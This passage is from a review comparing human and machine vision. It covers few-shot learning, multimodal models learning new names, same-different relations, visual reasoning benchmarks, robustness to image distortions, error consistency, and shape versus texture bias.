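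Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on 1,000 categories that were not in a ResNet's training data. Given five examples of each of two categories, the method classified 98.6% of new pictures correctly. They also applied it to recordings from 168 sites in monkey IT, made while the animals viewed pictures of 64 objects, and it was 84% accurate. On the same pictures, accuracy was 80% with features from AlexNet and 93% with features from the ResNet. IT therefore supports few-shot learning about as well as the networks do, and 84% probably understates what the whole area could support, because 168 sites are a very small sample of it.

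However, the brain and the networks achieve accurate few-shot classification in different ways. Li and colleagues report that D rises steeply in a network's early layers and falls in the last ones, while in monkeys it stays low in both V4 and IT. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, measured the same quantities in human brain scans. Regions of cortex that supported more accurate few-shot classification had centres farther apart, whereas in most network layers the higher accuracy came from a higher D.

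### Categories that the features do not favour

A network trained on photographs of animals tends to separate natural groups, such as coatis and numbats, even if it has never seen either. *Lexical Consensus* (Vera, 2026) tested what happens when a new word covers an unnatural group. The learner received five small photographs for each of three invented words, so guessing would be right a third of the time. It used features from a frozen DINOv2 network. When each word stood for one ordinary category, such as frogs, prototypes gave 94.3% accuracy. Accuracy was 84.7% when a word covered two similar categories and 53.0% when it covered two very different ones. Replacing prototypes with a method that keeps every example, or with a trained readout, barely changed these figures.

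Visual similarity mattered more than similarity of meaning. In a follow-up with 100 categories, Vera compared pairs that look alike but are unrelated in meaning with pairs that are related but look different. The learner scored 87.7% on the pairs that look alike and 82.4% on the related pairs. A few-shot learner of this kind can therefore learn names from a few examples, but mostly for groups that pretraining already represents as similar. Vera did not test people, who may also find it hard to learn a word that means "frog or lorry" from five pictures.

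### Characters and objects that people have never seen

The best-known test of one-shot learning is Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) reports an experiment in which people saw one drawing of an unfamiliar character and had to find another person's drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. People chose wrongly 4.5% of the time, compared with 13.5% for a CNN trained on other alphabets and 3.3% for a program with the built-in assumption that characters consist of pen strokes.

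The network's disadvantage did not last. In *Attentive Recurrent Comparators* (2017), Shyam, Gupta and Dukkipati reported an error of 1.5% for a network that looked back and forth between two drawings and had no built-in knowledge of strokes. Omniglot no longer separates people from machines on classification. Its creators also set other tasks, such as drawing new examples of a character and inventing characters in the style of an alphabet. In a 2019 progress report, they found much less improvement on those tasks and noted that many researchers had made the classification task easier.

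Omniglot's characters all appear at about the same size, in the middle of the picture. Han, Roig and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and translation-invariance for novel objects in human vision*, tested how well people recognize a new character at other sizes and positions after seeing it once. They showed Korean letters to people who knew no Korean. One letter appeared for 33 milliseconds, too briefly for an eye movement, followed by either the same letter or a similar-looking one. Participants said whether the two matched, so guessing would be right half the time.

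Size made no measurable difference. When both letters appeared at the centre of gaze and one was ten times as large as the other, the ten participants still averaged over 83% accuracy. Position did matter, especially for small letters. A letter two degrees of visual angle high, about four times the width of the full moon, remained easy to match when it reappeared seven degrees from the centre of gaze, but accuracy for a letter half a degree high fell significantly at only one degree. Three native Koreans did well at distances where the other participants struggled, so people's tolerance for changes in position comes partly from experience with the particular shapes.

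Han and colleagues then trained two kinds of network on handwritten digits of many sizes and positions, and tested them on the Korean letters. An ordinary CNN handled digits of different sizes, but it was much less accurate than people on resized Korean letters. It also didn't reproduce the drop in accuracy that people show away from the centre of view. The other network processed the image at several scales at once, with coarser detail toward the edge, as the eye does, and it reproduced both human patterns. The researchers conclude that tolerance for size is probably built into human vision. The result is stronger evidence that built-in size tolerance would be useful than that people are born with it, because the CNN had seen only ten digits, while the participants had decades of experience of seeing objects look larger or smaller as their distance changed. Han and colleagues acknowledge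 that people may develop this ability through learning.

Three-dimensional objects are harder for people to learn than letters. Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, had 70 people learn to tell apart 64 pairs of unfamiliar computer-generated objects. Each picture appeared only once, for about 200 milliseconds, and showed the object at a random size, position and angle on a random background. The participant pressed one of two keys and then learned whether the choice was right.

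People could only guess on the first trial, but after one example they were right 65% of the time. They needed about four examples to reach 75%, and after 99 trials they averaged 87%. For the most difficult tenth of the pairs, average accuracy was only about 65%. People's reputation for learning from one example comes largely from stimuli like handwritten characters, which always face the viewer, whereas objects that can turn take longer to learn.

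Lee and DiCarlo compared these learning curves with 2,408 models, each combining one layer of a CNN pretrained on ImageNet with one of seven simple learning rules. The features stayed frozen, and after every trial the rule adjusted only the weights that turn features into a choice, using the same feedback that people received. The models that used deep layers came close to the human curves, including which pairs people found hard, though none accounted for all the consistent patterns in the human data. This is good evidence that adults can learn a new object mostly by adjusting how they use existing visual features, while the visual system itself barely changes. If so, people and networks differ at this stage mainly in the quality of the features they acquired earlier.

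### Multimodal models and new names

Current AI systems usually do not need a new readout for each category. A multimodal model accepts pictures and text together, so a user can show it a labeled example and ask about another picture without changing the model's weights. Most of the recent comparisons with people used this approach.

*Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) used 90 things, from ordinary chairs to objects that resemble nothing real, and gave each an invented name. The researchers altered each picture step by step and asked people and models how well the name still applied. Thirty people gave 2,400 ratings on a seven-point scale. For both people and models, changes in shape made the name fit less well than changes in texture did, but the models still accepted the name for pictures that people rejected. When a familiar thing was given a new name, such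 as a chair called a "blomwich", the models usually still treated it as a chair, much as young children assume that a thing has only one name. The tested models, such as GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were already old when the study appeared.

Examples helped people recognise actions much more than they helped models. *VideoNet* (Yadav, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and models could tell if a clip showed a named action, using 1,000 specialised actions such as particular figure-skating jumps. Non-experts were right 69.1% of the time without examples, and seeing three example clips raised this by 13.6 points. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gained 2.9 points on average from examples, and one Gemini model lost 4.8 points. Fine-tuning a small model on about 160,000 clips improved its score by 11.5 points, roughly the gain people got from three clips.

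Other tests from May 2026 gave similar results. *KamonBench* (2026) tests models on Japanese family crests, which combine a few motifs according to rules. Given five labelled crests, Claude Opus 4.7 described none of 20 new ones correctly and GPT-5.4 described one, while a ViT trained on the researchers' own crests got all 20 right. In *MMCL-Bench* (2026), which teaches a rule or procedure through pictures and then sets a problem, the best model solved 26.5% of 102 tasks. In many of the failures, the model misread only one coordinate or skipped only one step.

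Newer models do better when the task is to work out what a name refers to. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that if someone says "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, a listener cannot tell from that one event which aspect of the scene the word means. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) turns this problem into a test. The model receives one picture from a new category and a few from outside it, then has to sort further pictures into members and non-members. In the artificial version, every picture shows an animal with a certain shape, texture and pattern, and one of these three features defines the category. The score averages the accuracy on members and on non-members, so guessing gives 50%.

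Given a hint that a single shape, texture or pattern defines the category, Gemini 4 Argon scored 90.4% and GPT-6.1 Terra 88.6%, compared with about 61% for pretrained networks that only compared overall similarity. Without the hint, the two models scored 74.8% and 71.4%. Ogata and colleagues infer that models have trouble working out which definitions to consider.

The drop may be weaker evidence about the models than this suggests. With three attributes there are seven possible definitions, since any one, any two or all three might be required. Suppose one non-member shares the example's texture and pattern but has a different shape. This rules out texture alone, pattern alone and the two together. The four remaining definitions all include shape, and only the hint reduces them to one. Without it, a careful person would also be unsure about an animal with the right shape and the wrong texture.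 The benchmark's main results include no human scores that could settle this.

Ogata and colleagues also used photographs of 297 species that scientists had described since 2025, which are unlikely to have appeared often in the models' training data. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 97.5% when the non-members came from other branches of the same phylum, but 75.7% when they belonged to the same genus. The difficulty here is seeing small differences between close relatives. Some models also had trouble seeing the artificial pictures accurately. InternVL3.5, an open model with 38 billion weights, scored 95.9% when the researchers gave it correct written descriptions of the pictures, but 68.1% when it worked from its own.

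### Same and different

Some categories depend on how shapes relate to each other, so a pair of identical stars and a pair of identical blots can belong to the same one. Fleuret, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test*, devised 23 such problems using randomly drawn outlines, with rules such as two shapes matching or one lying inside another. People usually grasped the rule from a handful of examples, while the computer programs of the time still did far worse after thousands.

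Prototypes cannot solve the "same" problem unless the features already encode whether the shapes match. Suppose a picture holds two shapes, each either a star (0) or a blot (1), and the two features are the identities of the left and right shapes. The pictures of matching shapes are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and those of different shapes are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both categories have the same average, (0.5, 0.5), so the method cannot tell them apart, and no other weighted sum of these two features can separate them either. Adding a feature that is 1 when the shapes match and 0 when they differ makes the problem trivial. The network therefore has to learn a new visual feature that compares the shapes.

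In *Not-So-CLEVR*, Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) found that CNNs trained from random weights learned spatial rules fairly easily but struggled with rules about whether shapes were the same or different. The networks failed when the shapes and their positions varied too much for the networks to memorise the combinations. Primates, birds, rodents and even insects can learn such relations, and the researchers suggested that brains do so using attention and mechanisms that group the parts of an object, which the CNNs lacked.

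Pretraining removed much of this difficulty. Funke and colleagues, whose network did poorly on same-different puzzles when trained on only 1,000 images, found that a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet passed 90% on all 23 problems after about 28,000 images of each. This shows that a CNN can represent the relation, but not that it learns it as people do, from a handful of examples. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, tested whether networks had learned the relation itself or only its appearance in the training pictures. After further training on one kind of shape, some pretrained transformers judged same or different almost perfectly in very different kinds of picture. A transformer compares patches with one another in every layer, and the star-and-blot example requires this kind of comparison.

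### Rules as text, rules as pictures

ARC-AGI-2 tests whether a solver can work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, each a "before" and an "after", and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 scored 3%, according to Chollet and colleagues (2025) in *ARC-AGI-2*. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

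People see ARC's grids as coloured squares. Language models usually receive them as text, with a digit for each colour, so they do not have to find the shapes in an image. The ARC-AGI-2 result is therefore strong evidence that a machine can now learn an abstract rule from two or three examples, but it provides little evidence about whether a machine could do so from images.

People still do much better than models on tests that use real pictures. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 puzzles modelled on children's workbooks and standard tests of visual development. The puzzles need little language or knowledge, and most can be solved by looking carefully, without learning a new rule. Sixteen adults and a range of models from late 2025 took the whole test. The table gives the adults' percentage of correct answers on some of the tasks, and the best score any model reached.

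| Task | Adults | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Find the same figure | 80.0 | 26.5 |
| Find the different figure | 87.5 | 56.3 |
| Count stacked blocks | 100 | 20.5 |
| Follow lines through crossings | 100 | 83.3 |
| Continue a logical pattern | 100 | 67.9 |
| Continue a rotation | 100 | 70.0 |
| All 388 puzzles | 94.1 | 49.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model overall, scored low at finding two identical figures. This does not mean that it lacks the idea of sameness, because the figures are nearly alike and the task depends on fine detail. Chen and colleagues think that models lose such detail when they turn shapes into something like words. In one case, a model described the outlines of four jigsaw-like pieces at length and still chose the wrong one.

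Groups of 20 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12 also attempted 20 of the puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds but above the three-year-olds, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that three-year-olds solve such tasks effortlessly. Most of the other models scored below the three-year-olds. All the children came from one school, and 20 puzzles allow only a rough comparison.

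*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models on 522 questions about what a picture or video implies, such as whether a car would fit a parking gap or why a man has stopped running after a bus. People answered 93.1% correctly and GPT-6 Astra 53.6%. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 30.0%, so the gap is closing quickly. The test provides no examples to learn from, but it helps show why models get answers wrong. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers from the 25 models by cause and found that 53% came from misreading what was visible, 41% from failing to infer something that was not shown, and 5% from faulty reasoning.

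The way the researchers chose the questions explains part of the human lead. They wrote 3,466 and kept only the 522 on which every reviewer agreed, which removed questions that divide people, but they did not remove questions that models find hard. Participants were right 85.7% of the time even when they felt unsure of their answers.

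## Accuracy and errors when test images differ from training images

Robustness tests change how images of familiar categories look, whereas few-shot tests introduce new categories. Researchers take photographs with known labels, alter them, for example by adding noise or blur, and ask people and networks to name the object. They repeat this at several strengths of alteration and plot accuracy against strength. Because the correct answer stays the same, a drop in accuracy as the alteration gets stronger means that the alteration is causing mistakes.

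Averaging the accuracy curve into one score loses information. Suppose a network scores 100, 90, 60, 20 and 6% at five increasing strengths of noise, and a person scores 90, 80, 60, 35 and 11%. Both average 55.2%, but the network is more accurate in mild noise and the person is more accurate in heavy noise. The average also depends on which strengths the researchers include.

People were clearly more accurate than three CNNs when Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested both on twelve kinds of image alteration. Accuracy was about equal when only the colours changed, but people had a small lead at low contrast and a large one on noise, blur, rotation and eidolon distortions. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 90 people and 52 networks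 on 17 sets of altered images. Average accuracy was 43% for AlexNet, 56% for a standard ResNet, 73% for a ViT pretrained on 14 million images and 83% for Noisy Student, a CNN also trained on 300 million machine-labelled images. The last two were more accurate than people, and training set size affected accuracy more than network design did. People were still more accurate on five of the 17 sets: sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, blurred images and pictures with conflicting shape and texture. They saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, so they might have done better with more time.

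### Whether the networks had seen the distortions before

In the 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on distorted photographs. Each network beat people on the distortion it was trained on, but this skill barely carried over to other distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than chance on images with uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, even though the two look much alike to people. So a high score on noisy images is evidence of general robustness only if the network was not trained on similar noise.

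When networks learned from ImageNet alone, researchers could be fairly sure that test images differed from the training images. The usual test was ImageNet-C, which Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, describe as 75 common corruptions related to noise, blur, weather and digital faults. But networks now learn from hundreds of millions of web images, many of them blurred, snowy or badly compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million web images with captions, and easily found images resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions.

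SWAG, the network with the most training images in the Bern study, was more accurate than teenagers on noisy images but less accurate on eidolons, a type of distorted image. This may be because noise is common in photographs and eidolons are rare online, so SWAG would have seen far more noise in training. The study did not test that explanation.

People have also been exposed to visual disturbances such as fog, rain and faded prints. Geirhos and colleagues reply that people can cope with unfamiliar disturbances too. Someone who has never seen a shower of confetti can still recognise the people and floats at a carnival parade. The participants in their experiment could not have seen most of the exact manipulations before, but they did well on many of them.

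### Removing familiar images from the training set

Researchers can test the effect of exposure by removing training images that resemble the test images and training the network again. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) applies this test to CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with their captions. CLIP names an object by choosing the category whose written description best fits the picture, so it doesn't need a classifier trained on labelled images. It does very well on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet's categories.

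Of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, 3.1% had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training photographs. CLIP named 35% of the drawings correctly when LAION contained nothing similar, and up to 69% when it contained a copy. This correlation alone doesn't prove that copies improve accuracy, because a typical drawing of a cat is probably easier to recognise than an odd one, and the web is also likely to contain more pictures like the typical one.

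Mayilvahanan and colleagues found each test image's closest match in ImageNet and deleted every LAION image that was even closer, so that LAION was no more similar to the test images than ImageNet was. When trained on the remaining images, CLIP was less accurate on some tests, but its accuracy stayed high overall, so close copies explain only a small part of its advantage over networks trained on ImageNet. The researchers also trained CLIP on only the 100 million LAION images most similar to six common test sets. It did about as well as when trained on a collection twice the size, which suggests that many of the other images contributed little to these scores.

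Deleting close matches leaves many other drawings in the collection. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), by some of the same researchers, describes a stricter version. They trained a classifier to separate natural photographs from renditions, such as drawings and paintings, and used it to build a collection of 57 million natural photographs. CLIP did significantly worse on renditions when trained only on these photographs.

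The two results are consistent. CLIP does not need to have seen a particular drawing of a cat to recognize it, but it does seem to need training on drawings of some kind. Children also see many drawings, so this need alone does not distinguish CLIP from people. It does mean that CLIP's score on sketches is weak evidence of how it would handle a style of picture missing from its training set.

### Six distortions designed to be new

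Li and colleagues took another approach and made distortions too strange to be common on the web. They named their test LAION-C and gave each of its six distortions five strengths:

- Mosaic replaces small tiles of the picture with other photographs of similar average colour.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short vertical strokes.
- Glitched shifts blocks of the picture sideways and separates its colours.
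- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 overlapping squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.

The researchers applied the distortions to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 everyday categories, which produced 131,040 test images, and ran 58 models on them. Nineteen people completed 11,400 trials. In each trial, the participant saw a distorted picture for 2.5 seconds, far longer than in the earlier studies, and then had two seconds to choose one of 16 icons. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

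The researchers checked the novelty of LAION-C's distortions in three ways. The first was the search that had found pictures like those in ImageNet-C. Next, they compared difficulty and found that most models did much worse on LAION-C than on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C. But low accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a distortion is new, because a picture can also be hard when little of the object remains visible. Finally, they used the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images lie in a network's features. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. LAION-C as a whole is therefore less like ordinary web images than ImageNet-C is, but LAION may still contain some similar pictures, since photographic mosaics and glitch effects are popular online.

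The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five strengths. "Best model" is the highest score among the 18 models that Li and colleagues list individually, and the model with that score varies by row. The last two columns give the scores of a large ViT before and after the researchers trained it further on about 336,000 photographs with the same six distortions.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | ViT before | ViT after |
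|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 67.4 |

The best models beat the best person by a wide margin on the checkerboard, shapes and stickers distortions. On the other three, their scores were close. The best person led by 4.4 percentage points on mosaics and half a point on glitched pictures, and people beat every model when the vertical lines were strongest. Each person apparently saw only two of the distortions, in 300 pictures each, so the "best person" for each distortion is the best of about six. With 300 pictures, a score near 58% is uncertain by more than five points either way, so the lead on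 mosaics could be chance.

Overall, the average person scored 47.0%, and the best scores for each distortion averaged 55.2%. EVA-G, a ViT trained to fill in hidden parts of images, scored 67.5%, while a ResNet trained on ImageNet alone scored 19.9%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, multimodal models from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2%. Current multimodal models may well do better.

The models' lead is harder to dismiss because the researchers chose distortions that would challenge models. But a distortion that is absent from the training images can still resemble part of the training method. Li and colleagues suggest that training to fill in hidden patches may have prepared models such as EVA-G for shapes and stickers, which also hide parts of a picture. The stickers cover 66% of the object at the weakest level and 92% at the strongest, so some models may also be using the visible background, for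 example by answering "boat" because the picture shows water, without recognising the boat itself.

The further training showed that the distorted pictures still contain enough information to name most of the objects, and that exposure can greatly improve accuracy. The ViT improved from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, and from 19.4% to 90.0% on the strongest lines, while its accuracy on undistorted photographs hardly changed. No person practised on the test distortions, so the last column is not a comparison with human ability. The gains for shapes and stickers are less certain, because the paper's breakdown by strength does not match its averages for those two.

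### Ordinary photographs with unexpected objects

Unedited photographs can also be difficult. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected about 40,000 yes-or-no questions for *OODBench*, each asking whether a picture of an everyday or driving scene contained a certain object. They looked for objects that have little to do with the main subject of the picture or that appear in an unusual form, using CLIP and a similar network, BLIP-2, to score how well each object's name fitted its picture. An object counted as hard if both networks scored it as a poor match, and as moderately hard if only one did.

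GPT-4o answered 92.0% of the questions correctly for ordinary objects, 73.4% for moderately hard ones and 65.1% for hard ones. Gemini's scores were 91.1%, 71.8% and 63.5%. Guessing would give 50%. Several smaller models did worse, mostly because they overlooked objects, which would be dangerous in a self-driving car. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's score on the hard objects to 73.5%, but it lowered GPT-4o's score on the ordinary ones by 13.8 points.

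Some of the drop comes from how Lin and colleagues selected the questions. They chose objects that two networks had trouble with, then tested other networks, some of which use CLIP to process images. The picture crops that Funke and colleagues re-examined had the opposite bias. Lin and colleagues' main results include no human scores. People labelled these objects in the original collections, so the objects can be seen given enough time, but we do not know how well people would recognize them at a glance. The ten models tested are from the GPT-4o generation.

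### Whether people and machines fail on the same images

Two observers can have the same accuracy and still make different mistakes. Error consistency measures this image by image, and Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed it for comparing people with networks. It asks how often both are right or both are wrong, and subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance:

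error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two accuracies are p and q and the errors are unrelated, the expected agreement (both right or both wrong) is p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q).

Suppose a person names 80 of 100 pictures correctly and a network names 70. By chance, both would be right on 56 pictures and both wrong on 6, so the expected agreement is 0.62. If both are actually right on 62 pictures and both wrong on 12, the observed agreement is 0.74, and the error consistency is (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.32. The person also gets 12 of the network's 30 misnamed pictures wrong, compared with the 6 expected by chance.

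The highest score this pair could reach is about 0.74 rather than 1, because the network makes ten more errors than the person and those ten cannot be shared. Scores from small samples are also unreliable. With 160 pictures, two observers with these accuracies but unrelated errors would usually score between −0.15 and 0.15.

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 CNNs with people on line drawings, silhouettes and pictures with conflicting shape and texture. The consistency between people's and CNNs' errors was close to zero for the drawings and the conflicting pictures, so a CNN's errors on these pictures were little help in predicting a person's. The CNNs were less accurate than people but agreed with one another more than people did. CORnet-S, a recurrent network then considered one of the best models of the ventral stream, made much the same errors as an ordinary ResNet.

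Training on larger collections of images made networks' errors more like people's, but less reliably than it improved accuracy. In the 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, CLIP's errors had the highest average consistency with people's, at 0.281, against 0.208 for a standard ResNet. Noisy Student, the most accurate network, scored 0.169. On the five test sets where people were more accurate than most networks, more accurate networks also made more human-like errors, and on sketches some networks came close to the consistency between people. On the other twelve sets, more accurate networks did not make more human-like errors.

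The same study suggests that shared training images help explain why networks agree with each other so much. On line drawings, a ResNet and the older VGG-16, both trained on ImageNet, had an error consistency of 0.68. Two copies of the same ResNet, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a version of it repainted in the styles of other pictures, scored only 0.10. The training images therefore affected errors on line drawings more than the network's design did. The gap was much smaller for silhouettes, where the two figures were 0.71 and 0.67. Some of the difference between people and networks may also come from what they have seen, though the experiment compared only networks.

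On LAION-C, error consistency between models and people ranged from about 0 to 0.4, although the caption to the paper's plot gives 0.15 to 0.45. Li and colleagues infer that models have become more accurate without becoming more like people. Supporting that inference requires knowing how consistent people's errors are with each other, which their data cannot show because no two people saw the same picture. In the Bern study, error consistency between people averaged 0.361. If it were similar on LAION-C, the most human-like models would already be near the human level.

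In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 2021 human data and grouped the distortions by how hard they were for people, since "blur 10" and "noise 0.2" have no common scale. For each distortion and strength, they converted people's accuracy p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), subtracted the average for undistorted pictures and divided by the spread of the undistorted scores. For example, if people are right 95% of the time on undistorted pictures (2.94 in log-odds) and 60% of the time on a blurred set (0.41), and the spread is 0.5, the blurred set scores (0.41 − 2.94) / 0.5 ≈ −5.1. A noise level that also scored −5.1 would count as equally hard.

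The scores fell into four groups, ranging from images that were almost undistorted to images so distorted that people could only guess. Xu and colleagues left out the most distorted group, because observers who are all guessing have no meaningful errors in common. They measured agreement by combining error consistency with how often two observers gave the same wrong answer. For the moderate and severe groups, they divided each model's agreement with people by the agreement between people.

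No model came close to the human baseline. Vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from pictures and text together, were the most human-like overall. CNNs were about as human-like as these models under moderate distortion but fell behind under severe distortion, where ViTs caught up with the vision-language models. Rankings of designs can therefore mislead if they ignore how hard the images are.

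The kind of distortion mattered too:

- Under moderate noise, CNNs' errors were much like people's and ViTs' errors were less so. Under severe noise, the CNNs' error consistency with people was close to zero.
- Severe blur had the same effect on CNNs, while vision-language models stayed unusually consistent with people.
- Low contrast was the main exception for CNNs, which kept up with the other designs even when it was severe.
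- ViTs had a clear advantage on severe eidolon distortions.

Only four people saw each distortion at each strength, so the human baseline for any single condition is rough. Xu and colleagues also do not determine how much of the difference between the model families comes from design and how much from training, because the vision-language models differed in both training data and training method. They suggest ViTs hold up better than CNNs under severe distortion because they rely less on fine texture.

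## Shape, texture and contour: which cues each side relies on

A network and a person can both label a photograph correctly using different features of it, but they make different errors when those features indicate different labels. Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of cows and 1,000 of camels. All but 20 of the cows stand on grass, all but 20 of the camels stand on sand, and 100 of the camels have their humps out of view. Classifying by the ground gets 40 photographs wrong, while classifying by the hump gets 100 wrong. A network trained on this set will therefore give the ground a lot of weight and may call a cow on a beach a camel. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training images but fails elsewhere.

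Doubling this collection with more photographs of the same kind would leave the ground as the better cue. But if 300 of the cows stood on sand and 300 of the camels on grass, the ground rule would make 600 errors and the hump rule still only 100. Variety matters more here than the number of images, and a web collection of billions of images may help partly because it contains more cows in unusual places. The network's design also affects which cue it relies on. Small filters in the first few layers can detect a patch of grass, whereas relating a hump to the legs below it takes many more layers.

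Vision researchers have studied texture, the fine surface pattern of an object, more than any other suspected shortcut. Skin texture is a good cue for identifying elephants in photographs, but toy elephants and drawings of elephants lack it.

### A cat's outline filled with elephant skin

Taking texture away seems the obvious test, and Robert Geirhos and colleagues began with it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). Their CNNs recognised ordinary photographs about as well as people did but far fewer black silhouettes, and the gap was wider still for drawings that showed only edges. However, silhouettes look nothing like the training photographs, so the networks may have failed because of the distribution shift. The researchers therefore made pictures that kept the general look of photographs but contained two cues that disagree. They used style transfer, in which a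 program repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to fill the outline of a cat with elephant skin. The observer picks one of 16 everyday categories, and both "cat" and "elephant" count as correct. The score is

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

where N_shape is the number of pictures the observer names by their shape and N_texture the number named by their texture.

Suppose a network sees 200 such pictures and gives the shape's category for 30, the texture's for 90 and another category for 80. Its shape bias is 30 / 120 = 25%. A second network gives the shape's category for 15, the texture's for 5 and another category for 180. Its shape bias is 15 / 20 = 75%, although it identified the shape half as often as the first.

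Scores also depend on how researchers combine categories. Lu and colleagues, who trained networks on images that sharpened as a child's eyesight does, report the median of separate scores for each category. If three categories gave 1 shape decision out of 10, 2 out of 10 and 90 out of 100, the median would be 20%, but pooling all the decisions would give 77.5%. Small differences between papers' scores therefore mean little.

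In the 2018 experiment, people followed shape in 95.9% of the decisions that matched either shape or texture. The CNNs, all trained on ImageNet, mostly followed texture. VGG-16 chose the shape in 17.2% of such decisions, GoogLeNet in 31.2% and AlexNet in 42.9%. Geirhos and colleagues also repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of paintings, so that surface patterns no longer predicted the label. Training on these pictures made the networks rely more on shape and improved their accuracy and robustness.

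### Scores after 2018

Shape bias has since risen substantially in some networks, but more training images have not always meant more shape bias. In the Bern study of children, BiT-M classified images by shape more often than SWAG, which had about 250 times as many training images. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reported a shape bias of 87% for a very large ViT trained on about 4 billion images, which is close to the figure for the youngest children in the Bern study and below that for adults.

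Google's Imagen, which generates pictures from text, scored higher still, following shape in 99% of its decisions. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned it into a classifier in *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers*. They added random noise to a test picture, had Imagen remove the noise on the assumption that the picture showed a cat, and measured the error. They repeated this for every category and chose the one with the smallest error. Imagen's training on noisy pictures may explain its reliance on shape, since noise hides fine surface detail sooner than it hides an outline.

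Language also affects the score. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Are Vision Language Models Texture or Shape Biased and Can We Steer Them?*, found that multimodal models often follow shape more than their own vision component does. Changing only the wording of the question moved shape bias between 49% and 72%. So the score depends partly on how the observer interprets the question, which may be as true of people as of models. On a much smaller scale, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that adding language guidance when training image classifiers shifted them markedly toward shape.

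Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper from the company BrainChip, argues that texture bias comes from the design of purely feed-forward CNNs, which pass signals in one direction only, and that more data or augmentation will not remove it. This is hard to defend as a claim about shape bias, because Lu and colleagues raised an ordinary ResNet's shape bias to 83% by changing only its training images, and *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) found that pretrained networks gave more shape-based answers than the same networks with random weights. Kayyam's argument is stronger if "shape" means the arrangement of a whole object, which the cue-conflict test does not isolate.

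### What the cue-conflict score leaves out

A picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin has no correct label, so asking observers to name it measures which cue they prefer, not how well they can use either one. A network could be excellent at recognizing objects by shape and still answer by texture.

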